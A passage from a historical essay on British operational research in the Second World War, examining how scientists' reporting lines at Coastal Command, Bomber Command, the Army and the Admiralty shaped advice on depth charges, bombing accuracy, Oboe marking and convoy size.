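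Some improvements required the Navy's help. In late 1941 only 40 per cent of the aircraft sent to escort convoys more than 600 miles from shore found them. The section calculated that up to 90 per cent could do so if aircraft and ships made radio contact at 100 miles. The Navy was reluctant to break radio silence, so in the procedure that came into general use, the aircraft transmitted continuously and a ship answered only with a short signal giving its bearing. Early attempts often failed for ordinary reasons such as wrong codes and too few staff. Headquarters used the section's findings to press for better training, and in the last four months of 1943 fewer than 1 per cent of aircraft using the procedure failed to meet their convoy.

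The number of aircraft was the hardest thing for the command to change. Williams had a simple equation for what more of them would achieve:

sightings = *a* × *h* × *S* × *D*

Here *a* is the aircraft's average speed, *h* the hours flown, *S* the effective width of the strip it searches, and *D* the number of surfaced U-boats per unit of area. Speed, hours and sightings came from the command's records. The Admiralty could estimate *D* fairly well in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic, so the section could work out *S* and forecast the results of a larger effort. It predicted that an offensive there would be decisive. Powerful opponents thought the offensive would waste aircraft that could be bombing Germany.

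In March 1943, after meetings of the government's Anti-U-boat Committee, Joubert's successor Sir John Slessor strengthened the Bay patrols, but not at the expense of convoy escorts or the bombing offensive. From May to the first week of August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22. The U-boats then went back to crossing submerged by day, and in October 70 crossed and one was lost. McCue judges the scientists' predictions about the Bay more right than wrong. Slessor later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts" and that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". The scientists reported to him, so they could not properly appeal to anyone above him.

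### The 600-pound bomb

Joubert had also disagreed with his scientists about the weapon itself. On 31 March 1942, just before the first Torpex charges arrived, he complained that neither of the command's two types of depth charge had given satisfactory results. He wanted a 500-pound weapon that crews could drop from 5,000 feet, according to *Coastal Command 1939–1945*, a doctoral thesis by Andrew Hendrie, who had served in the command's aircrew. The weapon became the 600-pound anti-submarine bomb. When Torpex raised the success rate to only 6 per cent, not the 20 he had hoped for, Joubert became even more convinced that the command needed a bigger bomb.

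The section thought the crews were less accurate than they reported. The crews put their typical error at 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side. The section worked backwards from the damage to U-boats and got errors of about 60 and 25 yards, according to Lancaster University's account of the bomb-weight controversy. The crews' figures could be right only if the charges were weaker than the tests suggested. If the section's figures were right, a heavier bomb would make matters worse, because an aircraft could carry fewer of them. The section proposed more and smaller bombs, of perhaps 100 pounds each, to officers who thought 250 pounds too little.

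Joubert and his air staff accepted the crews' figures. Baxter points out that blaming the aim would have reflected badly on Joubert's own men, though Joubert may have sincerely believed their reports. The operational research scientists had the right to tell Joubert that he was wrong, but Baxter cites the historian Christina Goulter's finding that none of them was at the meeting where officers decided to go ahead with the bomb. It is unclear whether anyone meant to keep them out. They had some part in the project, since Hendrie records that Williams helped to run trials and reported on them in December 1942.

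The command fitted aircraft with cameras that photographed attacks through a mirror, and the section used the photographs to measure where the charges had fallen. The errors along the line of flight were 50 to 60 yards, far more than the 20 that the crews claimed. The sticks of charges were centred about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower because pilots were following the command's own instructions to allow for the U-boat's forward movement, and were allowing too much.

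Using these measurements, the section reversed part of Williams's original advice and recommended spacing the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36. A stick of six charges would then be 500 feet long instead of 180, so an error of 60 yards was less likely to put the whole stick beyond the target. The section calculated that the share of attacks that succeeded would rise from 19 to 26 per cent. The command accepted the recommendation in March 1943, the month after Slessor replaced Joubert. Coastal Command's Tactical Instruction 41, as transcribed on an aviation forum, made 100 feet the rule for crews who aimed by eye.

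The 600-pound bomb entered service by June 1943 and sank one U-boat that year. Over the whole war, crews dropped 97 in 28 attacks, compared with 5,790 Torpex charges in 1,170 attacks. C. H. Waddington, who headed the section after Larnder and wrote its history, called the decision to develop the bomb "almost certainly a mistake". He was hardly neutral, and 28 attacks are too few to measure the bomb's worth. The bomb also had the advantage that crews could drop it from above the worst of a U-boat's gunfire. Even so, the section had been right about the aim, and its commander had chosen the bomb on the assumption that the section was wrong.

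The share of attacks on visible U-boats that were lethal rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent by 1944. The shallow setting and Torpex can't explain most of this rise, because the command had both in the second half of 1942, when only about 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat. That figure may include attacks on submerged targets, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Crews also practised much more once they knew how badly they had been aiming. For part of 1943 U-boats stayed on the surface to fight back, which made them more dangerous but easier to hit. Naval officers at headquarters, who interviewed crews after attacks, also contributed to the improvement. The Air Ministry history records only that the section claimed a share of the credit, a claim that seems fair.

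### Larnder's rules for reports

Larnder took over the section at the end of 1942, and in June 1943 he set out how its members should write and circulate their reports. His comparison with the court jester fits the section's record well. Its scientists told the air staff that their radar policy was mistaken, that their crews missed by three times the distance they claimed, and that the commander's favoured bomb was the wrong choice. There is no sign that anyone lost a post for saying so. The scientists also had a duty to be useful, and Larnder wanted their reports to make definite recommendations wherever possible and to estimate what the command would gain from any action they called for.

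The rules for releasing a report to outsiders were much stricter. A scientist first sent the draft to the branch whose work it most concerned, suggested who should receive it, and asked the branch to draft a covering letter. The Commander-in-Chief, or the Senior Air Staff Officer in his absence, then had to approve both the report and the letter.

Larnder gave the example of an investigation that finds the best way to use a piece of equipment, but also finds that the command has consistently used it poorly. He wrote that other commands should hear the first conclusion, but that "no good will be served" by telling them the second. The section should rewrite the report so that nobody outside the command could infer the poor use.

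This is the clearest evidence of the arrangement's drawbacks. Another command would receive correct instructions without learning that experienced crews had been getting it wrong for months, and so would miss the best reason to check its own crews. An instruction to centre the stick on the conning tower, for example, would have sounded like what every pilot believed he was already doing. Learning that Coastal Command's sticks fell 60 yards ahead, partly because of its own training, might have persuaded another air force to fit cameras. Nothing suggests that the section hid this finding, and it worked closely with Canadian and American analysts, but Larnder's rules would have made it natural to leave out.

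The ministries could be misled in the same way. During the argument over the bomb, Joubert told Sir Henry Tizard, scientific adviser to the Air Ministry, that the 250-pound charge was ineffective unless it practically hit the U-boat. Joubert's own scientists thought the charge was adequate but the aim was poor. The section's estimate of the aiming error had reached the Ministry of Aircraft Production, but only because Joubert's Senior Air Staff Officer chose to pass it on.

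Larnder's rules had some merit. A branch that expected its failures to reach rival commands would have been slower to open the files the scientists depended on. Some of the frankness inside the headquarters was probably possible only because the results stayed there. The paper is a set of instructions, so it can't show how often the section removed an embarrassing conclusion. But Blackett had told the Admiralty in 1941 that reports should circulate widely, down to the aircrews, except where secrecy prevented it. Less than two years later, the head of the section he had founded was telling its staff to protect the command's reputation as well as its secrets.

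## Bomber Command: direct access to a commander with fixed views

Larnder described the sections as responsible only to their Commander-in-Chief, but according to the Air Ministry history, Bomber Command's section answered to the Senior Air Staff Officer and, once the post existed, to the Deputy Commander-in-Chief. The head of the section, Basil Dickins, also had direct access to the Commander-in-Chief "at all times". In practice his immediate superior hardly changed, because Robert Saundby was Senior Air Staff Officer when the section began and Deputy Commander-in-Chief by early 1944.

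The value of Dickins's direct access depended on the commander. From February 1942 that was Sir Arthur Harris, who was convinced that heavy bombers could defeat Germany without land armies. One of Dickins's staff later said that Dickins never told Harris anything unwelcome. Harris praised the section warmly, and the historian who has studied its papers most closely largely takes his side.

### One analyst, two reporting lines

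Dickins had been studying bomber losses for a year before the section existed. In June 1940 A. E. Woodward-Nutt, of the Directorate of Scientific Research at the Ministry of Aircraft Production, began to examine them on the advice of a committee under Tizard. Dickins, from the same directorate, took over the work. From August he wrote a monthly report called "Phenomena connected with enemy night tactics". Squadrons sent in hurried, incomplete summaries after each operation. Dickins checked these against the crews' combat reports, then worked out how interceptions varied with height, position and the phase of the moon.

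Bomber Command's section was formed on 18 September 1941 under Dickins, and it continued these reports under a new title until the end of the war. So for thirteen months an official of a technical ministry had obtained the command's records and produced an analysis good enough for the command's own scientists to continue. Blackett argued that secrecy kept such data from outsiders, but evidently this was not true of all of it.

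The new post gave Dickins a wider range of questions. His ministry reports had ended with conclusions about how effective the German interceptions were. The section also had to find the causes of casualties, "so that steps can be taken to reduce them", and to assess the bombing itself. It went through navigators' logs from 1941 and found that on 61 per cent of 178 sampled sorties the navigator had never fixed his position. It helped to run trials of new equipment and posted scientists to the bomber groups, where they worked as "one man sections". When G. A. Roberts, who had moved from Fighter Command's section, wanted to test a way of dropping flares, he could use No. 3 Group's best crews for flights over the Isle of Man, which a ministry official would have found hard to arrange.

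When his reporting line changed in September 1941, Dickins also moved to the headquarters and acquired a staff, which grew to 36 by the end of 1942 and to 82 by 1944. His employer stayed the same. The physicist Freeman Dyson joined the section in July 1943, aged nineteen. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalled that the Ministry of Aircraft Production still employed the section's civilians so that they could give senior officers independent advice. The administrative line was therefore separate from the reporting line, as in the US Navy's group, and in theory this protected Dickins if he annoyed Harris.

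### The Butt report

The most damaging finding about Bomber Command in 1941 came from outside it, a month before its operational research section existed. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked D. M. Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat to compare night bomber crews' claims with the photographs their cameras had taken. Butt examined about 650 photographs taken between 2 June and 25 July. He reported on 18 August that, of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the smoky industrial Ruhr. A circle of five miles' radius covers nearly 79 square miles, so many of the crews that came within five miles would still have bombed open country.

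The Air Ministry history gives the result as "about a quarter" of the bombers that claimed to have attacked. That was Butt's figure for Germany alone, and his figure for all such claims was a third. Some historians instead write that one bomber in five reached its target, because they count every aircraft sent out. About a third of these never claimed to have attacked, so the share of the whole force that came within five miles was roughly

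2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 ≈ 22 per cent.

The evidence had obvious weaknesses. The historian Richard Overy, in a talk printed by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2013), pointed out that the cameras were new, crews had to work them by hand at the most dangerous moment of the flight, and the sample covered only a tenth of the sorties. Nearly half the photographs did not show the moment of bombing. Overy also thinks historians have exaggerated the report's influence. The Air Ministry had made its own inquiries into accuracy in April and June, and in its directive of 9 July it had already ordered the bombers to attack industrial and working-class districts for most of each month.

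Bomber Command's leaders resisted the findings. Sir Richard Peirse, the Commander-in-Chief, could not reconcile them with the damage he believed his crews had done. Yet in October 1940 he had told Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that only a fifth to a third of his aircraft found their primary target. Saundby objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that squadron commanders tended to give the cameras to the crews they trusted least, though Harris later thought the commanders gave them to their best crews. A month afterwards, Saundby became the officer the new section reported to.

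Bomber Command's own section soon reported even worse results than Butt had. In October 1941 Dickins's scientists surveyed the three months since July and found, according to Overy, that only 15 per cent of bombs had fallen within five miles of the target. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Butt counted aircraft and the section counted bombs. By October Churchill had already told Portal that Butt's paper required his "most urgent attention", and Portal had accepted that night navigation was among the RAF's greatest problems, so the section was confirming bad news that the Prime Minister already had. Nobody can say whether Dickins would have been as blunt, or Saundby as willing to listen, if the section had made the discovery itself in July.

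Butt had the advantage of not needing Bomber Command's permission to reach the Prime Minister, because Cherwell took the report there. But Cherwell was hardly neutral. In the spring of 1942 he used the inaccuracy of the bombing to argue that destroying German houses was the best the command could do.

### Bombs on the target per aircraft lost

Peirse asked for the section in August 1941, and he wanted it to make operations more efficient "in terms of bombs on the target per aircraft lost". Suppose that each bomber carries *b* tons, that a share *p* of the tonnage lands on the target, and that the Germans shoot down a share *q* of the bombers. The measure is then

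(*b* × *p*) / *q*.

With invented figures, if each aircraft carries 2 tons, 20 per cent of the bombs hit and 5 per cent of the aircraft are lost, the command lands 8 tons on target for every bomber it loses. It can double this by doubling accuracy or halving losses. The section soon organised itself in the same way, with one subsection studying the success of night operations and another studying the losses.

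The formula leaves out the value of the target, so a ton of bombs on a suburb counts the same as a ton on an oil plant. Following it literally would have meant bombing only the French ports, which were easy to find and a short flight away. Nobody intended that, because targets were chosen separately. The Air Ministry set the policy in its directives. Its directive of 14 February 1942, issued shortly before Harris arrived, told the command to concentrate on the morale of the German population, particularly that of industrial workers. Harris chose each day's target within that policy.

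The section also lacked the evidence to judge the policy. The Research and Experiments Department of the Ministry of Home Security estimated how much production German factories had lost, using what it had learned from German raids on Britain. Dickins's scientists mainly established where the bombs had fallen. For years they counted a bomb as accurate if it fell within three miles of the aiming point. By that standard, the command eventually reached 95 per cent accuracy. Analysts could report this improvement without knowing whether it had brought the end of the war closer.

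### Target marking with Oboe

The command could take up advice quickly when it served its aim, as it did with the section's best-known proposal, which concerned Oboe. Oboe was a radio system in which ground stations in England measured an aircraft's distance and signalled to the crew when to release its bombs. It was very accurate, but the stations could handle only a few aircraft at a time. Its designers at the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the radar laboratory, were developing it for precision bombing and expected it to be used against small targets such as the battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*.

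Dickins suggested that the few aircraft with Oboe should mark the target for all the others, and Roberts worked out the details. The command's Air Staff supported the idea at once, and developing Oboe became a top priority. In March 1943 a force led by Oboe aircraft made a very successful attack on Essen, in the Ruhr, where Butt had found the worst results. The section estimated that raids with Oboe in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by the Pathfinder Force, the specialist squadrons that found and lit up targets for the rest.

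That estimate came from scientists judging their own chief's idea. An effective marker bomb also became available at about the same time as Oboe, according to an account of Oboe's development on the Signals Museum site. The Pathfinder Force had previously lacked satisfactory markers, and only nine of the 26 attacks it led between August 1942 and January 1943 had gone better than the section would have expected without the force. Some of the threefold gain was therefore due to the new bomb.

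The proposal was the easiest kind of advice to give because it suited the command. It promised more bombs on the target, needed only a small number of special aircraft, and didn't require anyone to admit that the target was the wrong one. Senior officers were also used to the idea. The section had proposed marking targets with flares in late 1941, and the deputy to the Senior Air Staff Officer had replied that he would base a programme of experiments on its paper. Harris had made a crude target marker for his own squadron in Mesopotamia in the 1920s. The reporting line let Dickins put the idea straight to the officers who would use it, and they could press the laboratory for the equipment.

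### Dyson's verdict

Dyson thought that Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice". He was harsher in *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998. He said that a section existed to find out what was really happening and tell the commander what he was doing wrong, and that Dickins was useless because he never did the second part.

In Dyson's main example, he and his superior, Reuben Smeed, who led the work on losses, wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber and reduce the crew from seven to five. They thought that the lighter aircraft would fly 50 miles an hour faster and that the gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press this on Harris, although Harris "might even have listened". If Dyson is right, Dickins had direct access to Harris but did not use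 it to argue for removing the turrets.

Dyson blamed this on Dickins's standing. Blackett was a famous scientist with a university post to return to, so he could threaten to resign, and he had served as a naval officer. Dickins was a career civil servant. This plausibly explains why two men with similar rights of access might use them differently. It is less clear why Dickins's career would have depended on Harris, who did not employ him. Perhaps a complaint from a Commander-in-Chief could have ruined him at the ministry, in which case having a separate employer gave him little protection.

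In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, another part of the interview, Dyson made the larger charge that the command needed someone to say its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody did, though Blackett would have. But Harris was carrying out a policy that the Air Ministry had laid down and the War Cabinet had approved, so he could not simply have abandoned it on Dickins's advice. Dickins could not easily have taken the argument outside the command either, because a commander controlled what his section sent out. Dickins would also have needed the other ministry's estimates of the damage to make the case.

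Dyson was not well placed to know what passed between the two men. He worked in a subsection in trailers behind the main buildings, and he described seeing Harris only in a passing car. His account of the turrets probably came from Smeed. He gave the interview 55 years after joining the section, and he wrongly thought that Blackett had started with the Navy and that operational research had then spread to Coastal Command.

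Dyson did know what Dickins's junior staff believed and how they worked. He remembered that the command disliked civilians wandering around its squadrons to collect information, so most of them stayed in their offices. His friend Sebastian Pease was an exception only because squadrons needed his expertise in a navigation system. The Air Ministry history gives a more cheerful picture, with scientists attached to groups, but both accounts can be true of a section with more than 80 members. Dyson was describing his own working life here, so this evidence deserves more weight than his opinion of conversations he did not hear.

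### Harris's praise and Wakelam's minutes

After the war Harris wrote that without the section many problems would have remained insoluble, and that others would have cost far more airmen's lives. This is good evidence that he valued what he received, but it reveals little about what Dickins kept from him, because a commander whose analyst brought only agreeable news might well write the same.

The historian Randall Wakelam, a former Canadian air force officer, used the headquarters files to trace several reports from Dickins through the staff to Harris and back (*Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, 2011). In July 1942 the section reviewed twelve attacks on Essen and found that only the most determined crews reached the aiming point, while weaker ones held back. The head of the operations staff agreed that the command's present methods had proved useless against Essen. Saundby endorsed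 the paper, and on 19 August Harris ordered it sent to the groups and told them to brief crews from it before the next attack.

In February 1944 Dickins gave Saundby a study that called for new tactics against the German night fighters. A committee approved it, and Harris wrote, "I agree. Most of this has already been in our minds". The command sent out the new tactics on 22 March, about six weeks after Dickins submitted the study. Just over a week later it sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg on a long straight course without diversionary raids, and lost 95 of them. Wakelam thinks the scientists' recommendations might have saved many of the crews.

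These minutes disprove the strongest form of Dyson's claim, because Harris was told that his methods were failing and accepted it. In the cases Wakelam describes, though, the papers reached Harris through Saundby, so they show the ordinary reporting line in use, not the right to bypass it. The minutes also can't settle the question of the turrets, since a proposal that Dickins decided not to press might have left no minute.

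Wakelam's method has a similar limit. In a review of Wakelam's book *The Science of Bombing*, Gordon explains that Wakelam looked for five steps: the commander or his key staff defined a problem, they passed it to the section, the section did the research, it reported back, and the commander or his staff put the solution into effect. A section could meet this test in full without ever raising a question that its commander had not asked. Gordon also criticised Wakelam for relying too heavily on the section's own history, which Dickins signed. That history is the source for Dickins's statement that the commander and his deputy always welcomed frank advice, even when they had not asked for it. Dickins knew best what he had told Harris, but he also had the most reason to remember it favourably.

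### The argument over railway yards

Before the invasion of France, Harris used the section's work in a dispute with the Allied Expeditionary Air Force. On 31 December 1943 he told Saundby to prepare a paper on what Bomber Command could do to support the landings. He wanted it to emphasise that heavy bombers were generally ineffective against small targets and that railways were "an entirely unprofitable target". In February he argued against the Allied Expeditionary Air Force's plan to bomb French railway yards, citing the section's calculations that a yard of 50 acres would need 110 sorties with Oboe marking, or well over 1,000 with H2S, a less accurate radar carried in the bomber.

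Solly Zuckerman, the scientist who advised the expeditionary air force, disputed Harris's case, and the bombers attacked the yards. The section then reviewed the results and found that on eleven targets the command had used 1.72 times the weight of bombs first estimated, and that four of them still needed daylight attacks on important buildings. Wakelam takes this as support for Harris's doubts. But the other seven did not need a further attack, and the Air Ministry history says that the section's planning methods had "considerable success" against the French yards. Even the original figure of 110 sorties was only about a seventh of the force that Harris sent to Nuremberg. For yards within range of Oboe, that figure was at least as good an argument for the plan as against it.

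There is no sign that Dickins's scientists altered their figures to suit Harris. They worked out what an attack would require, and Harris decided which side of the argument to use their answer for. Because Zuckerman answered to a different headquarters, he was free to challenge Harris.

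## Supply ministries and central headquarters: the Army, the Navy and the dispute of 1943

When Harris argued with the Allied Expeditionary Air Force over the French railway yards in February 1944, each headquarters had its own scientists. The Air Ministry, which was above Bomber Command, had employed a full-time scientific adviser for only three months. Before that it had relied on its Operational Research Centre, which dated from October 1941 and passed on the sections' reports but could not direct their work. According to the Air Ministry history of operational research in the RAF, meetings at the ministry grew rarer, stopped after February 1943 and resumed only in January 1945. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Operational Research Committee*, which probably covers the same meetings, lists minutes for only 21 between October 1941 and January 1946.

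The Director of Scientific Research at the Ministry of Aircraft Production did more and more of the work of keeping the sections in touch with the radar laboratory and with the other services' scientists. One of his deputies, R. S. Capon, helped to recruit the sections' staff. So the ministry that supplied the equipment was already doing much of the co-ordination when it asked for control as well in 1943.

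### The producer's claim

In the summer of 1943 Tizard pointed out to Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that the Air Ministry was the only service ministry without a full-time scientific adviser. Blackett advised the Admiralty, and the physicist Charles Ellis advised the Army Council, which ran the Army. The scientists at the Ministry of Aircraft Production were not directly responsible for advising on purely operational problems. The Air Staff, the officers who directed operations under Portal, agreed with Tizard and wanted an eminent scientist who could guide the command sections. George Thomson, professor of physics at Imperial College, took up the post on 8 November. The Air Staff intended him to answer to their Vice-Chief and to have no seat on the Air Council. To avoid a clash with the Ministry of Aircraft Production, they stressed that requests for equipment need not go through him.

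The Director of Scientific Research objected anyway, because he thought Thomson's duties overlapped with his own. His ministry was the "producer", responsible for researching, developing and making new equipment, and he argued that it should therefore appoint and control all the scientists working for the Air Ministry. His strongest argument was that the command sections had drawn their staff only from his ministry.

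This was partly because the reorganisation of 1940 had moved the Air Ministry's own development and production staff there, as Air of Authority's *Air Ministry Civil and Support Departments* explains. But the argument had some force, because an employer who knows all the scientists can move a good one from a command that has plenty to a command that has none, and nobody was doing this properly for the RAF. However, an employer can recruit people without directing their work. The Ministry of Aircraft Production already employed Dickins's staff while they worked for Harris. If it had also set their tasks, scientists who found that crews could not use a new bombsight would have been reporting this to the people who had ordered it.

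The Air Staff replied that operational research was different from giving technical advice. They said that the other ministry's scientific organisation was not qualified to help with many of the RAF's operational and logistical problems, and that sections answering to a Commander-in-Chief did not fit that ministry's system of control. They denied that the other ministry had any right to be the RAF's only adviser or to control any part of the RAF. They conceded only that it would have to supply the scientists while the war lasted, and so should have a representative at the Air Ministry to deal with staffing.

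The point about qualifications was the weaker part of this reply, since the people who had solved the RAF's operational problems had themselves come from the Ministry of Aircraft Production. They had learned to do this by working at a command, on questions the command needed answered. Their experience supports the Air Staff's conclusion, but not for the reason the Air Staff gave.

The ministries put off the question of control until the war was ending. In the summer of 1945 they agreed on a division suggested largely by Slessor, by then the Air Council's member for personnel. The Air Ministry's scientific adviser would advise on the "user" aspects of equipment, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production on the "producer" aspects, meaning research, development and production. The best height at which to fly with an existing radar set would be a user question, for example, while the design of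 the next set would be a producer question. The line is harder to draw during a device's first months in service, which Blackett had wanted everyone to treat as part of its trials. The ministries partly recognised this difficulty, since they expected the two advisers to keep in close touch.

It also put the Air Ministry's adviser in control of all the research sections, including those at the commands. This formally overrode the precedent that Douglas had set at Fighter Command. But Thomson had resigned in December 1944, and the Air Staff did not appoint his successor, the astronomer H. R. Hulme, until 1946, so the new arrangement had no permanent adviser for months. It was also not tested in war. Early in 1946 the Ministry of Supply absorbed the Ministry of Aircraft Production.

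### The Army's analysts in a radar establishment

The Army had already tried something close to what the Director of Scientific Research wanted. In September 1940 Blackett formed a group for Anti-Aircraft Command that worked for the command's general, Sir Frederick Pile. Its members included physiologists, mathematicians and surveyors without specialist knowledge of radio, and they spent much of their time at gun sites during the night raids on London. They found that sloping ground or a nearby metal hut could make even a properly adjusted radar set misdirect the guns. The Army then had to lay mats of wire netting around the receivers to give the radar an artificial level surface. A laboratory that tested the set on a good site could easily have missed the problem.

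Blackett left for Coastal Command in March 1941. In May his old team and an anti-aircraft radio school became the Operational Research Group of the Air Defence Research and Development Establishment, a radar laboratory under the Ministry of Supply. At about the same time, Fighter Command's scientists were making the opposite move, from reporting to a laboratory to reporting to a commander. The historian Terry Copp (1994) writes in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* that the Army's choice ensured its scientists would have very little direct connection with the Army.

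The War Office, the Army's own ministry, soon gained a share of control. But a Member of Parliament who asked about operational research in August 1942 put his question to the Minister of Supply, Sir Andrew Duncan. According to Hansard (1942), the record of parliamentary debates, Duncan replied that seven sections were at work in Britain and the Middle East. He said that they were the joint responsibility of the Army Council's scientific adviser and a controller in his own ministry, and that they would eventually cover practically all classes of equipment. His answer makes the sections sound concerned mainly with equipment, although he had been asked which classes of equipment they would cover.

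The Air Ministry history provides better evidence. It records that by May 1942 the group had begun to study military operations but was concerned "chiefly with the improvement of new weapons and equipment". So the work did lean towards equipment while the group belonged to the laboratory, but it is less certain that the laboratory caused this. The group had grown out of radar and anti-aircraft gunnery, where equipment was the main problem. The Army also resisted anything broader. Sir Charles Darwin, Ellis's predecessor as scientific adviser, had terms of reference that let him suggest methods of waging war, but the heads of the Army's branches, who sat on the Army Council, opposed interference in operational matters.

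In February 1943 the group separated from the radar establishment and became the Army Operational Research Group. It expanded to eight sections, several of which still dealt with types of equipment, such as radar, signals, guns and mines, while others studied infantry operations and the Army's work with aircraft. By the end of the year it also had sections for time-and-motion studies and battle analysis. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of a former member's papers (2024), the tenth section began by studying the effects of bombardment and expanded into the general quantitative study of warfare.

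The work broadened after the group left the laboratory, but Darwin and the group's superintendent, the South African physicist Basil Schonland, had wanted this for some time, and a larger staff made it easier. The group's old habits also continued after the move. In 1944, about a year after the group left the laboratory, Schonland agreed to go to Normandy as a scientific adviser on condition that he could reverse the "highly technical turn" that operational research there had taken.

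### Sections with the armies

The Army also had separate sections overseas that worked for commanders in the field, but this did not guarantee them access to the battlefield. In 1942 a section at General Headquarters in Cairo proposed to study how well anti-tank guns performed. The study could be done only in the battle area, where no officer from headquarters except the Commander-in-Chief could go. The section sent to Italy in 1943 wrote fifteen reports, twelve of them about the accuracy and effect of artillery, but had no means of getting local commanders to act on them. One member blamed the lack of "a powerful sponsor". A Canadian captain in the section eventually won the attention of Eighth Army's headquarters with a study of how fast the soil dried in the Po Valley.

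Ellis tried to do better for 21st Army Group, which General Bernard Montgomery was to lead in Normandy. He asked Montgomery whether he wanted a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery is said to have replied, "I observe my own battles." He did accept a scientific adviser and a larger section, but he refused a formal link with the Army Operational Research Group in England because he would not let outsiders see operational information. Blackett had warned that secrecy would keep such data from the technical establishments, and here it also kept the data from the Army's own central analysts.

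Schonland became the adviser, with the rank of brigadier and easy access to Montgomery's chief of staff, Francis de Guingand. He could take anyone he wanted from the group in England, so the field section depended on that group for staff. The section reached Normandy on 24 June 1944, while Schonland was still in England, and found nobody at the local army headquarters interested in its work. Michael Swann, a member trained as a zoologist, recalled that its members could drive to the fighting in half an hour, spend the day there and return in the evening to discuss what they had seen. They chose their own problems, such as how to locate German mortars and where shells were penetrating tanks.

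On 7 July Bomber Command attacked Caen in support of the army. Swann and a colleague, H. A. Sargeaunt, went to see the results without waiting for orders, and found that the bombing had had little effect on the next day's battle. Schonland, who had by then arrived, took their report to de Guingand. Headquarters told the section to study every later attack of this kind, so that the army would have its own assessment.

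The section found that a British heavy attack covered a circle about 1,000 yards across, whatever the weight of bombs, and that the centre was often in the wrong place. Such attacks destroyed few German troops and little equipment. Their main benefit was to lower German morale, but only briefly, so the section advised against bombing to demoralise the enemy unless ground troops could follow up at once. Scientists in England could have measured the craters from photographs, but would have found it much harder to learn how the defenders had fought afterwards.

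In August the section went to Mortain, where the RAF believed that Typhoon aircraft firing rockets had stopped a German armoured attack. Pilots claimed to have destroyed 89 tanks. The army's scientists searched the area on the ground and from a light aircraft, and found 43. Only seven showed signs of rocket hits. Crews had abandoned another seven undamaged and destroyed four themselves, perhaps because they feared air attack. Even if the Typhoons get the credit for all of these, the total is

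7 + 7 + 4 = 18,

or about a fifth of the claim. The Germans might have towed some wrecks away, but Schonland thought it would have taken "fairies in Normandy" to remove so many.

The 2nd Tactical Air Force, which flew the Typhoons, had its own operational research scientists at Mortain. Its earlier studies had already shown how inaccurate rockets were. Yet its headquarters, in a note added to the army's report, accepted the facts but denied that they could support "recommendations for changes in weapons, tactics or operational doctrine". Neither section had authority over the other's commander, and no scientist above them could settle the disagreement.

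Schonland then negotiated an agreement for joint investigations, and the two sides wrote four reports together in the following autumn and winter. One found that an even chance of hitting a small gun position required 350 rockets from 44 sorties. If each rocket has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, then

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁵⁰ = 0.5,

which makes *p* about 0.002, or one hit in 500. The joint reports recommended using Typhoons in close support mainly for their effect on morale. An agreement between the two headquarters had produced a conclusion that the army's section could not have imposed on the air force.

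The field section had produced more than forty reports when it disbanded in July 1945. Swann thought the Army had not appreciated the work enough, while Schonland insisted that the work had influenced many operations. Schonland was better placed to know, but it was also his job to make sure the Army acted on the findings.

### The Admiralty's own analysts

The Navy kept its analysts at central headquarters. The National Archives' *Admiralty*, a catalogue of their reports, describes Blackett's scientists as directly responsible to the Vice-Chief of the Naval Staff. They became a department in 1944. They occasionally sent observers to naval commands, but the Navy, unlike the RAF and the Army, did not attach permanent sections to its commands.

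A central group suited the Navy better than it would have suited the RAF. The Admiralty directed operations at sea as well as supplying the fleet, so its scientists worked close to officers who could give orders. It also controlled its own research laboratories. Sir Edward Appleton's Thomas Hawksley Lecture on wartime science lists the Admiralty's Director of Scientific Research alongside the heads of research at the Ministries of Supply and Aircraft Production. A dispute like the one of 1943 would therefore have stayed inside the Admiralty, whereas the Army and the RAF had to deal with scientists who worked for another minister.

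Some of the Navy's questions also needed a central answer. One of the problems that Blackett's scientists studied was the best size for a convoy, and Copp counts this among the work that reshaped Allied strategy. The geometry explains why size mattered. If ships keep the same spacing, the area of a convoy grows in proportion to their number, but its perimeter grows only with the square root. Doubling the number of ships lengthens the perimeter that the escorts must guard by a factor of

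√2 ≈ 1.41.

A larger convoy therefore needs fewer escorts per ship. An escort captain could not act on that, but the Admiralty could change the size of every convoy.

In the First World War, having an analyst inside the Admiralty had not ensured that his work was used. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, the naval historian David Waters (2023) describes a mathematical analysis of how to defend ships in convoy by a Lieutenant-Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918 and ignored it, and Waters found it in the vaults after the Second World War. It is unclear whom Appleyard reported to. Blackett had a senior post and a staff, and he arrived with results from two other commands.

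Waters also gives an example of the harm that a central office can do. By his account, Churchill's scientific adviser, whom the editor of the article identifies as Cherwell, made the Naval Staff count as convoy losses ships that were sunk after their escort had left them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 ships sail in convoy, submarines sink five under escort, and they sink ten more after the escort has turned back. The true loss rate under escort is 0.5 per cent, but the official figure would be 1.5 per cent, making convoys look three times as dangerous as they were. Everyone who used the Admiralty's figures would have made the same mistake, whereas a wrong definition in one command's records would have misled fewer people. The story needs some caution, because Waters was furious with Cherwell and did not know whether the document that would prove his case still existed.

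Central analysts also needed data from the commands. The Air Ministry had set up the Air Warfare Analysis Section in 1940 under the mathematician L. B. C. Cunningham, and the section worked on a general theory of air combat. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, its theoreticians got reasonably reliable combat figures through their contacts with research groups in the field. The Navy's scientists had a similar source in Coastal Command's section, and Williams later followed Blackett from that section to the Admiralty.

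### A body without a head

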